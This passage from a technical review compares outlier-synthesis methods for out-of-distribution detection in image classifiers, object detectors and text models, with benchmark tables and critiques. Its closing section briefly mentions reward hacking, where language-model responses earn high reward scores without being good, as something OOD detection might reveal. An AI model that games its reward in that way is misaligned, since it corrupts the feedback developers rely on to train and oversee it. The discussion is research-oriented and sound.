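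Their method, HamOS, builds Markov chains: sequences of points in which each new point starts from the last. It works on a unit sphere, to which an extra branch of the network maps the features. For two neighbouring classes u and v with centres μᵤ and μᵥ, the chain starts at the point halfway between them on the sphere:

b = (μᵤ + μᵥ) / ‖μᵤ + μᵥ‖

HamOS measures the "OOD-ness" of a point z by its distance to the k-th nearest feature in each of the two classes, averaged:

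P(z) = ½ (‖z − z_{u(k)}‖ + ‖z − z_{v(k)}‖)

If these distances are 0.6 and 0.8, the OOD-ness is 0.7. It is low between the two clusters and rises towards the outskirts.

HamOS moves the chain with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that simulates a ball rolling over a landscape. The landscape's height is −log P(z), so the ball tends to roll towards higher OOD-ness. Each round gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a few small steps and proposes its final position. An exact simulation would conserve height plus kinetic energy, so the method accepts or rejects the proposal according to how far the computed sum has drifted. With small steps it accepts nearly every proposal, and a single round can cover a long distance.

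A second test keeps the chain out of the ID classes. For each class, HamOS estimates the ID density at the proposed point by summing contributions from nearby training features, then takes the highest estimate. It rejects the point if this density exceeds e^δ times the density at the chain's starting point, where δ is a margin the designer sets. HamOS collects training outliers from every round of the chain, so they range from borderline to obvious.

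Li and Zhang fine-tuned already trained networks for 20 epochs with each method. The OOD test sets for CIFAR contained digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, all far-OOD. CIDER, the comparison method that uses no outliers, trains the network to form compact, well-separated classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
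| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| CIDER | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% | 73.1% |
| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% | 69.9% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% | 76.1% |

HamOS includes CIDER's loss, so the difference between these two rows is the best guide to what the outliers add. The difference is about six points on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and less than two on ImageNet-1K. Li and Zhang report a 27% relative improvement over NPOS on CIFAR-10, which is an absolute drop of 3.9 points. HamOS scores inputs by nearest-neighbour distance, so it has to store features at run time.

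The VOS result on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, and its average was worse than the 22.9% of a post-hoc nearest-neighbour detector. NPOS did worse than VOS on ImageNet-1K, whereas Tao and colleagues found the opposite on 100 ImageNet classes. How well either method works evidently depends on the network and the training recipe.

### Geometrically constrained synthesis: one direction at a time

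Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, look for directions in which the ID features hardly vary. Their method, GCOS, applies principal component analysis to the features of each class. This finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the features vary along each. GCOS sets aside the top directions that together explain 90% of the variance, picks one of the remaining directions, v, and moves away from the class mean along it:

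z = μₖ ± αv

GCOS uses held-out ID images to set the range of the step length α. It computes the 95th and 99th percentiles of their squared Mahalanobis distances, then picks α at random between the values that would put the pseudo-outlier at these two distances. The idea comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from held-out data. This range is meant to produce outliers that are neither too easy to detect nor indistinguishable from ID features.

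If the variance along v is λ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the new point is α²/λ. For a Gaussian with 128 features, the number used in the main experiments, the two percentiles are about 155 and 168. The pseudo-outlier would then lie between 12.5 and 13 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and at the mean in all the others. Some ID images are at least as far from the mean overall, but hardly any would deviate so far in a single direction. VOS produces pseudo-outliers that are slightly farther from the mean overall, but their deviation is spread over every direction.

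A hinge loss then pushes the energy scores of pseudo-outliers to be more OOD-like than those of ID features by at least a set margin. GCOS sets this margin in each batch to the gap between the median and the 95th percentile of the ID scores.

Karzanov and Detyniecki concentrated on OOD inputs from the same domain as the training data:

- coloured digits, with the colours swapped at test time
- ten dog breeds, with five other breeds as OOD
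- industrial parts, with defective ones as OOD
- retinal photographs, with other eye diseases as OOD

GCOS had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 86.2% for VOS and 92.0% for NCIS, which generates outlier images. But when GCOS was run from five random starting points, its mean AUROC across the four datasets was about 91.4%. On the dog breeds, the main result was an FPR95 of 0%, while the mean over five starts was 24%. The advantage over NCIS is therefore doubtful, though the average advantage over VOS remains. The coloured digits keep their correct classes, so that test measures covariate shift more than unfamiliar content.

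The density estimates may also be a weak point here. The dog dataset has 1,394 training images, or about 140 per breed, which is barely more than the number of features. GCOS searches for directions with almost no variance, and with so few distinct images, a direction can appear to have almost none by chance.

Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. On 100 ImageNet classes with far-OOD test data, GCOS had a mean AUROC of 94.3% and VOS 94.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, VOS did better, with 87.1% against 82.5% for GCOS. Using GCOS's outlier placement with VOS's loss gave 83.6%, so placement seems to explain most of that difference.

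### BootOOD: mixtures with shorter features

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) relies on neural collapse instead of estimating a density. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues long after a classifier has learned its training set. The features of each class shrink into a tight cluster around the class mean, and the means become equally far from their common centre and from each other.

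BootOOD first trains an ordinary classifier to this stage. It then mixes the features of two images from different classes:

h = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the class means have length m from the common centre and there are C classes, the squared length of a mixture of two means is

m² [1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 + 1/(C − 1))]

For ten classes and an even mixture, the squared length is 0.44m², so the mixture is only two-thirds as long as a class mean. BootOOD increases this difference. A temporary branch of the network trains mixtures to take one of several target lengths, all shorter than ID features, and another loss term discourages them from pointing towards any class. The mixtures are made from features in the current batch, so their loss can change the layers that compute those features. A vector sampled from a fitted Gaussian isn't computed from an image, so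 its loss mainly affects the layers after the feature space.

BootOOD has no rejection step, so it treats a mixture with λ = 0.98 as OOD during training, even though the mixture's feature vector is almost the same as an ordinary ID image's and, with ten classes, about 98% as long. Wang and colleagues draw λ from a distribution that they can concentrate around one half to make such cases rarer.

BootOOD was tested mainly on near-OOD data. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 31.3%, compared with 34.5% for the post-hoc nearest-neighbour score, 45.0% for NPOS and 67.3% for VOS. Outlier exposure with real images was much better, at 19.7%. On CIFAR-100, BootOOD had an AUROC of 83.1%, against 81.6% for the best post-hoc method. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, its AUROC was 84.2%, against 83.3% for softmax confidence on an ordinary classifier. On far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200, it did worse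 than softmax confidence, with 89.3% against 90.1%. ID accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary classifier's on CIFAR-10 and rose on the other two datasets.

These results depend on using a different score for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the score was feature length, the quantity that BootOOD trains. On CIFAR-100, feature length had an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than chance, and the reported result came from the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. On ImageNet-200, the score was softmax confidence. Wang and colleagues state that they chose the scores with ID validation data alone, but such data cannot show how well a score separates OOD inputs, so a user with a new dataset would not know which score to choose.

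BootOOD and GCOS rest on opposite assumptions about where OOD inputs fall in feature space. In BootOOD, Wang and colleagues expect near-OOD images to fall between the ID classes, as an unfamiliar animal might fall between cats and dogs. Karzanov and Detyniecki's plots show GCOS outliers mostly on the far sides of neighbouring classes, where an ordinary classifier is confident. The CIFAR-10 results fit BootOOD's assumption better, although the two methods used different networks and losses. One cannot tell from ID features alone which assumption suits a given application.

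### Features that move during training

Every training step changes the network and so shifts its features. A pseudo-outlier that lay just outside a class may be inside it, or far away, a few hundred steps later. Methods that synthesise outliers during training therefore have to keep making new ones and updating their description of the ID data.

Starting outlier synthesis too early worsens detection, because the classes have not yet separated. Du and colleagues trained their PASCAL detector for 18,000 steps and switched on the VOS loss at step 12,000. When they switched it on at step 2,000 instead, AUROC fell from 83.4% to 78.6%. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed the first stage of BootOOD on CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose by 9.7% relative to the full method. That stage takes about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet-200.

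In VOS, a longer queue gives a better covariance estimate but contains older features, computed with earlier network weights. The features are oldest for rare classes, whose queues take many batches to refill. For the driving scenes, Du and colleagues cut the queue length to 300 because some classes had few labelled objects.

GCOS recomputes its distance thresholds from the held-out images at the start of every epoch and makes new outliers in every batch. The search for suitable step lengths takes about 36 milliseconds per batch with ten classes, but 3.8 seconds with 1,000, because GCOS repeats the search for each class.

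Freezing most of the network largely avoids the problem. In *OVOR*, Huang, Chen and Hsu (2024) used NPOS to help a classifier learn new classes in stages. They kept a pre-trained image network fixed and trained only the final layer and a small set of additional inputs, called a prompt. They taught it ten groups of ImageNet classes one after another, using the same prompt throughout. At the end, they retested the earlier groups, telling the network which group each image came from. Accuracy on each group was within about two points of its original value and had usually risen slightly. When features are this stable, outliers need to be synthesised far less often, but a frozen network cannot learn to move OOD inputs away from the ID classes.

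## Generating outlier images

Unlike a pseudo-outlier sampled in feature space, an outlier image passes through the whole network, so training on it can change every layer. A person can also check that the image shows something unfamiliar. But the method needs an image generator, which may produce an image of one of the classifier's own classes by mistake.

### Training a generator to draw the boundary

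Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used a toy example to argue for training on outliers close to the ID data. They placed two classes of points in a square 100 units wide. With 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, the classifier stayed confident in empty areas near the classes. With the same number confined to a central square 40 units wide, it was uncertain everywhere except on the classes themselves, even where there were no outliers. Enough outliers would presumably fix the first case too, but the space of possible images is far too large to cover this way.

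Real outliers of the wrong kind can fail in a similar way. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, FPR95 on house numbers fell from 86.3% to 0.2%, but on Tiny ImageNet it rose from 86.4% to 90.1%.

To get outliers near the ID data, they modified a generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN, a generator G turns random vectors into images and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train against each other until the generated images resemble the training data. The modified version adds a term that depends on the classifier:

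min_G max_D  β · E_G[KL(u ‖ p(· | x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

E_G is an average over generated images, and β sets the weight of the new term. KL(u ‖ p) is the outlier exposure penalty minus its minimum, log K, so it is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability. This term pushes the generator towards images for which the class probabilities are nearly equal, while the other two terms keep the images close to the ID data. Training alternates between the three networks, and the classifier uses the generated images as outliers.

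With scenes as the OOD data, this lowered FPR95 from 86.0% to 60.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 53.7% to 1.1% for a house-number classifier. But the method was hard to train. The generator and the classifier both lower the KL term, and once the classifier is uncertain about the images it currently receives, the term no longer pushes the generator toward the rest of the boundary. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) found that even after much tuning, the generated samples followed only part of the ID boundary. The discriminator's updates are designed to raise the objective, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' argument that the alternating updates must converge because they keep lowering it.

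The GAN method did worse on larger photographs. In a 2023 comparison on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, its FPR95 was 85.4%, compared with 48.1% for softmax confidence on an ordinary classifier. It also lowered ID accuracy from 87.6% to 79.5%.

### Dream-OOD: unlikely embeddings turned into pictures

That comparison comes from Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, who replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a text prompt. They used Stable Diffusion, which was already trained, so the remaining problem was the prompt. It is hard to describe in words an image that lies just outside the ID classes. Their method, Dream-OOD, hands the model a vector instead:

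1. Align. An image network learns to turn each ID image into a vector z of length 1 that points in the same direction as T(y), the embedding that Stable Diffusion's text encoder gives to the name of its class. The text encoder stays fixed.
2. Sample. Dream-OOD adds noise to the outermost ID vectors and selects outliers in the same way as NPOS.
3. Decode. In a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish", it replaces the embedding of "jellyfish" with the sampled vector, rescaled to the same length. Stable Diffusion then draws the picture. Du and colleagues made 1,000 per class, or 100,000 in total.
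4. Retrain. A classifier trains on the ID images and the generated outliers with the energy-based loss from VOS. The OOD score comes from the same small network φ.

The loss in the first step is ordinary cross-entropy, with similarities to the class names in place of logits:

L = −log [exp(T(y)·z / t) / Σⱼ exp(T(yⱼ)·z / t)]

The temperature t is 0.1. If T has length 1 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own class name and 0.3 to the only other one, the odds in favor of its own class are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. A low temperature therefore turns small differences in direction into large differences in odds, and the images of each class form a tight cluster. Sampling can then reach points outside the cluster without moving far.

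Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 40.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.2% for the energy score without outliers and 46.7% for NPOS. On ImageNet-100, the averages were 38.8% for Dream-OOD, 48.7% for the energy score and 44.0% for NPOS.

Du and colleagues also tried simpler ways to steer Stable Diffusion. On CIFAR-100, adding noise to the class-name embeddings gave 45.3%, and averaging the embeddings of two classes gave 43.4%, although many of the averaged embeddings produced pictures that were still ID. Prompting with the names of other classes did worst, at 49.9%. On ImageNet-100, prompting with the names of the other 900 ImageNet classes gave an AUROC of 87.8%, below the 90.0% of softmax confidence without outliers, so a large supply of realistic pictures evidently isn't enough. Adding more noise also stops helping eventually, because it produces far-OOD pictures that do little to tighten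 the boundary.

### BOOD: stepping across a class boundary

Dream-OOD adds noise in random directions, so its outliers may not end up near a boundary between classes. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, kept the alignment and decoding steps but moved each vector deliberately towards such a boundary:

z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = z⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(z⁽ᵏ⁾), y))

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction that increases the classification loss for the true class y. BOOD uses only its sign, so every coordinate moves up or down by the same amount, α = 0.015, at each step. BOOD stops when the classifier no longer predicts y, or after 100 steps, and uses the number of steps as the distance to the boundary.

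BOOD keeps the 5% of ID vectors closest to the boundary, measured in steps. It moves them across with the same rule, then takes two more steps to get clear of the boundary. Suppose a vector's similarity to its own class exceeds its similarity to the only other class by 0.10, and each step reduces this margin by 0.03. The margin falls to 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and then −0.02, so the distance is four steps. Two more steps bring the margin to −0.08, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the resulting vector.

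BOOD relies on the region between two ID classes containing pictures of neither class. Crossing the boundary doesn't by itself make a vector OOD, because the other ID class lies on the far side. Liao and colleagues found that two extra steps after crossing the boundary worked best, and that with more steps the pictures could end up in the other class.

Decoding the selected boundary vectors without first pushing them across the boundary raised FPR95 to 99.6% and lowered AUROC to 7.8%, because the network had learned to reject pictures of its own classes. Pushing randomly chosen vectors across the boundary gave an FPR95 of 44.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full method, so the choice of starting points also matters a great deal.

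The improvement over Dream-OOD was very uneven:

| ID data | OOD test set | Dream-OOD, FPR95 | BOOD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 58.8% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) | 70.9% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 24.3% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN (scenes) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 46.6% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 40.31% | 10.67% |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 24.1% | 18.3% |
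| ImageNet-100 | Places (scenes) | 39.9% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN (scenes) | 36.9% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 54.0% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Average | 38.76% | 35.37% |

On ImageNet-100, the post-hoc method ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, reached an FPR95 of 41.17%. Generating 100,000 images, which took about 7.5 hours, and retraining the classifier improved on this by less than six points. On textures, the post-hoc nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 12.9%, far lower than with either generator.

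Tuning may explain part of the large gain on CIFAR-100, since Liao and colleagues seem to have compared settings on that dataset. Differences in image quality seem unlikely to explain it. Generated pictures, once shrunk to CIFAR's tiny format, may differ from real CIFAR images in sharpness or colour, so the network could learn to reject anything from another source. But the pictures that BOOD decoded without a push would share these flaws, and training on them ruined detection.

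None of the nine tests is a standard near-OOD test, such as CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Images from the boundary between classes should help most with such inputs, so the results leave BOOD's main idea largely untested.

### When the outlier is really familiar

A generator trained on ID images tends to produce ID content, and the rules for selecting unfamiliar images sometimes let it through as outliers. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this mistaken OOD generation in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*. Their examples include a supposed outlier that shows a horse, one of CIFAR-10's classes. FPR95 got worse as the share of such images grew.

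ATOL builds a practice task with its own ID and OOD halves instead of trying to filter out the errors. A generator turns random vectors from dense clusters, one per class, into the practice ID images, and vectors from everywhere else into the practice outliers. Extra training makes the generator preserve distances, so vectors that are far apart become images that are far apart and the two halves stay separate.

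The classifier then learns the real and practice classes, and learns to be uncertain on the practice outliers. An alignment loss pulls the features of each practice ID image towards those of real images with the same label. A practice "horse" therefore doesn't have to look like a horse for the network to learn to treat it as one. The network should then also separate real horses from whatever it separates from practice horses.

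Zheng and colleagues prove that the features of the practice outliers then fall outside the region of real ID features. The proof assumes that the network separates the two practice halves almost perfectly, and that practice and real ID images have matching features. An exact copy of a real horse among the practice outliers would break these assumptions, because the network has to give identical images identical features. So ATOL can reduce the harm from outliers that partly resemble real ID images, but not from exact copies.

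Zheng and colleagues reported that ATOL had an average FPR95 of 14.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.6% for Lee and colleagues' GAN and 26.7% for the best of the five GAN methods they tested. On CIFAR-100, ATOL's FPR95 was about 55%, and it rose to 74.2% without the alignment loss and to 92.9% when the two practice halves could overlap. A generator with random, untrained weights still gave 20.8% on CIFAR-10, so realistic outliers were not essential for these tests, which used digits, textures and scenes. A better generator lowered FPR95 to 8.6%.

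### Outliers painted into street scenes

Ordinary training teaches an object detector to treat everything outside its classes as background, so it may draw no box around an unfamiliar object, such as a sheep on the road. VOS can't flag the object then, because it only scores boxes the detector has drawn.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) painted outliers into photographs of traffic and trained detectors to find them as one additional class. They used ChatGPT to list 90 kinds of object that would be unusual in a street, from penguins to sofas, and Stable Diffusion to paint them over cars and other familiar objects or onto empty road.

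The image generator often painted another car instead of the requested object. Ilyas and colleagues caught these errors with Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. For a penguin painted over a car, they used the prompt "penguin . car". If the model found the penguin, they tightened the box around it. If it found a car, they restored the original picture and label, and if it found nothing, they deleted the box.

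Of 9,952 attempts to replace a car, 1,307 produced another car. Restoring these raised average precision (AP) on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. AP is higher when a detector finds more objects, draws accurate boxes and raises few false alarms. Tightening the original, loose boxes had a larger effect, raising AP on RoadObstacle, a test set of real obstacles on roads, from 1.3% to 46.9%.

In a comparison on the same street photographs, VOS found 16 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle. The detector trained with painted outliers found 474 and made 471 false detections.

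Ilyas and colleagues then kept the number of photographs fixed and varied the share of outlier images. The table gives AP on the familiar classes and on three sets of real unusual objects:

| Outlier images kept | Familiar classes | LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly | RoadObstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 29.9% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 30.4% | 26.2% | 48.2% |
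| 70% | 39.2% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 48.1% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 32.2% | 26.0% | 48.7% |

Using a quarter of the outliers gave more than 90% of the improvement on every test set and lowered performance on familiar classes by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 points for the full set. Part of the drop comes from painting over real training examples, which reduced the number of labelled bicycles from 2,285 to 1,447. AP fell by 3.5 points on bicycles but only 0.7 on buses, which were not painted over.

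Twenty of the 90 kinds of object also appeared in the test sets, so the detector might have just learned to recognise those. To check, Ilyas and colleagues removed all 20 and trained again. AP fell from 48.7% to 47.2% on RoadObstacle, from 26.0% to 25.8% on RoadAnomaly and from 32.0% to 30.5% on LostAndFound. Removing 20 kinds that were not in the tests lowered AP by up to half a point. With Grounding DINO as the detector, each removal lowered AP on LostAndFound by about four points, which suggests that variety matters more than matching the test objects.

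The check can't rule out all prior knowledge. The first detector had already been trained on COCO, whose classes include sheep and dogs, and RoadAnomaly contains flocks of sheep. But the detector trained without painted outliers had the same COCO training and reached only 2.4% on RoadAnomaly, so that earlier training alone doesn't explain the result.

### Reusing the background

Most ID photographs show some background as well as the labelled object. In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this background as outlier data, so they need no image generator. A convolutional network computes a grid of feature vectors, one for each part of the image, and averages them before classification. Ye and colleagues instead apply the final layer to each vector separately, and count a part as background if the probability of the image's true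 class is below a threshold δ.

The threshold δ is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred, so a part of an image counts as background if the network gives the true class a lower probability than random guessing would. This test can fail when the part shows an unusual view of the object or a second familiar object.

A short round of fine-tuning then shrinks the background vectors. For each vector zⱼ, the loss is

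max(‖zⱼ‖ − μ, 0)

with μ between 1 and 3, depending on the dataset. Vectors shorter than μ incur no penalty. Branches and flowers then contribute less to the average, and an OOD photograph that consists mostly of such scenery gets weaker features and a more OOD-like energy.

Fine-tuning took 30 epochs on CIFAR and ten on ImageNet-100. With ReAct's score, it lowered FPR95 from 27.8% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10, from 50.6% to 34.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 44.1% to 31.8% on ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 gain over ReAct, about 12 points, is twice BOOD's and required no generated images. The absolute figures are not comparable, though, because the two experiments used different networks, and ReAct's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 77.5% in Liao and colleagues' tests, compared with 50.6% here.

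Backgrounds helped most in detecting scenes. On textures, which look like neither objects nor ordinary backgrounds, the method had an FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 8.0% for a method that trains for compact classes.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that still generates images but needs less training. A language model that can read images lists what a photograph contains besides its main subject, such as the bamboo and railing around a panda. An inpainting model then redraws the photograph with this list as the prompt. The method uses an ordinary classifier to compute the energy of the new image, and uses the gradient of that energy to adjust the noise from which the image is generated. In one example, three rounds turn an hourglass into sky, clouds and vines in a similar composition.

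They used 50,000 such pictures to adapt CLIP. They kept its image network frozen and trained only a small added layer and the text features of some "negative labels", which are words for things outside the ID classes. On ImageNet-1K, average FPR95 fell from 25.4% with the unadapted negative labels to 14.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from Places and textures, while iNaturalist and SUN barely changed.

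Li and colleagues also ran near-OOD tests, which BOOD's evaluation lacks. Their generated images were meant to lie near the boundary, but FPR95 fell only from 74.7% to 71.7% on near-OOD data, compared with a drop from 25.7% to 17.1% on far-OOD data. Their near-OOD AUROC was 77.6%, below the 82.2% that a post-hoc score achieved on a classifier trained with all of ImageNet and ordinary image augmentation.

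## Generating outlier text with language models

A designer can prompt a language model for outliers in plain words, which is simpler than steering an image generator with sampled embeddings. Earlier methods for text had to rework ID sentences or take sentences from elsewhere. Many were designed for dialogue systems, which sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as changing the speaking speed. These systems should also detect requests they don't support.

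### Pseudo-outliers for dialogue systems

Writing unsupported requests by hand is slow. Crowd workers tried to write requests that fell outside all 150 intents in CLINC150, a dataset of requests, but only about 69% of their attempts did, according to *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019).

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, describe four ways to make outliers automatically: replacing phrases in ID sentences, mixing the features of different classes, generating outliers with a GAN or in feature space, and taking sentences from other datasets. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) mixes the features of two requests with different intents, much as BootOOD does with images, and also takes sentences from other datasets. The classifier learns to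 put all the outliers in one extra class. *DROID* (2025), a detector with only 1.5 million trainable parameters, still uses both synthetic outliers and ones from other datasets.

Replacing phrases is riskier, because a small edit may not change what the user wants. In an example from *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024), GPT-4 negated a question about luggage and produced "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which still belongs to the carry-on intent.

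Experiments only partly support the view that edited sentences are weak outliers. *Metric Learning and Adaptive Boundary for Out-of-Domain Detection* (Lorenc, Gargiani and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that uses no pseudo-outliers and learns a separate distance limit for each intent. It had higher overall accuracy in all six settings than the published results for ODIST, which edits ID requests with a language model. On banking requests with a quarter of the intents known, for example, its accuracy was 85.7%, against 81.7% for ODIST. But ODIST was better at finding OOD requests in two of the three CLINC150 settings. With three-quarters of the intents known, its F1 on OOD requests was 85.9%, against 78.4% for the other detector. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of OOD inputs caught.

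Some newer training methods don't generate outlier text. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) pairs a real request with three intents that don't match it, and trains a language model to answer that none of them fits.

### Prompting for near and far outliers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B Instruct write entire outlier texts. One of their in-distribution datasets was Civil Comments, which contains comments from news websites that a classifier sorts into toxic and non-toxic.

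To generate far-OOD text, the study first prompted the language model for ten questions on a subject such as school mathematics, with varied topics and difficulty. A second prompt gave the model five such questions and instructions to write five new ones with worked answers. Near-OOD text needed only one prompt, which contained labelled ID comments and instructions to write five texts of another kind, such as film reviews. Each review had to match the sentiment of its comment, positive or negative.

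Abbas and colleagues then removed texts that were invalid, repetitive, low-quality, or much too long or short. None of these filters checks whether a text is OOD.

The detector is Llama-2 13B with three outputs, two for the ID classes and one for outliers:

z = Wφ(x)

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of the text x, W is the final layer's weight matrix, and z contains the three logits. The OOD score is the softmax probability of the third class. Outlier exposure has no such class. Most training sets contained 6,000 texts, with similar numbers in each class.

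Another version keeps an existing classifier and adds a single output, p = σ(w · φ(x)), where σ converts any number into a probability. Training only the weights w leaves the classifier's own predictions unchanged.

Abbas and colleagues wrote their prompts with the test data in mind, although they describe the method as needing no external OOD data. In GSM8K, their mathematics test set, each final answer is marked with "####", and they specified the same mark in their mathematics prompt. In another prompt, they requested implicitly toxic statements about minority groups, the subject of the ToxiGen test set. The method therefore needs no OOD examples, but the designer has to know what the OOD inputs will be about.

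### Synthetic outliers compared with real ones

Eight of the nine dataset pairs test toxicity or harm detection. The harm detector's ID data come from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses sorted by type of harm. "Best post-hoc" is the lowest FPR95 among softmax confidence, energy, ReAct and DICE (which drops the less important weights in the final layer). "Real" is the same three-class model trained on outliers from the test dataset's training data.

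| ID data | OOD test data | Best post-hoc, FPR95 | Synthetic, FPR95 | Real, FPR95 | ID accuracy, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | GSM8K (mathematics) | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| Civil Comments | MBPP (Python problems) | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Civil Comments | SST-2 (film reviews) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 89.3% |
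| BeaverTails | GSM8K | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 82.0% |
| BeaverTails | MBPP | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.6% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% | 68.9% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% | 79.8% |

Without outliers, ID accuracy was 92.0% on Civil Comments and 83.5% on BeaverTails.

The perfect scores on mathematics and code are less impressive than they look, because these texts differ so much from news comments. Lang and colleagues report that language models without any fine-tuning on the ID data detect OOD text better than fine-tuned ones when the two come from different datasets. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) describes models without fine-tuning as "near perfect" in its full title. Abbas and colleagues did not test this low-compute alternative.

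On near-OOD text, synthetic outliers gave most of the benefit of real ones for Civil Comments but much less for BeaverTails. The ToxiGen result warrants some caution because a language model wrote both that dataset and the synthetic outliers, so a detector could benefit from recognising machine-written style. The film reviews are better evidence because people wrote them.

In a more demanding test, the prompts left out the OOD topic. A detector trained on synthetic versions of ToxiGen and GSM8K had an FPR95 of zero on MBPP, although its training data included no programming outliers. This shows some transfer between subjects, but both mathematics and code are far from the ID comments.

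A smaller generator, Llama 3 8B, also worked. FPR95 stayed at zero on GSM8K but rose to 13.6% on SST-2 and 18.8% on ToxiGen. When Abbas and colleagues used separate models for detection and classification, ID accuracy on Civil Comments stayed at 92.0%. Detection was about as good as with the three-class model, with an FPR95 of 8.1% on SST-2 and 14.5% on ToxiGen.

### Misaligned outputs and reward models

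The BeaverTails detector classifies a language model's responses as harmful or not and flags unfamiliar material. Its ID data are safe responses and non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating. Abbas and colleagues propose using such a detector to decide when a more resource-intensive system should correct a response, but they test only the detector.

At the usual threshold, the detector accepted more than half of the unfamiliar harms as familiar. For sexual content, drugs and weapons, ID accuracy also fell by 14.6 points. Training on real outliers lowered accuracy by 10 points, so most of this loss probably comes from the topics' similarity rather than the generated text.

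Catching more OOD inputs did not always reduce errors, either. In a test with Llama-2 7B, Abbas and colleagues discarded the 20% of inputs that each method rated most likely to be OOD. On the same dataset pair, their method removed 44% of the OOD inputs, compared with 27% for softmax confidence. Yet across all discard rates, softmax confidence led to slightly fewer errors, probably because it also removes ID inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. On Civil Comments with ToxiGen, their method did better on both measures.

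The ninth pair concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses during training from human feedback. Starling-RM-7B-alpha scores the better of two responses higher 98.0% of the time on chat but only 58.0% of the time on reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. Abbas and colleagues kept this model frozen and trained one added layer to separate chat (ID) from mathematics and code (OOD). The layer's accuracy was 94.8% when trained with synthetic outliers and 95.2% with real ones. They reported no post-hoc score for comparison.

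They argue that developers could train a better language model by ignoring the reward scores of flagged responses, but they did not train one. Ignoring all of those scores would also leave the language model without feedback on mathematics and code. They also suggest that OOD detection might reveal reward hacking, where responses earn high scores without being good. This is untested too, and such responses can occur in ordinary chat, where a detector that recognises subject matter may miss them.

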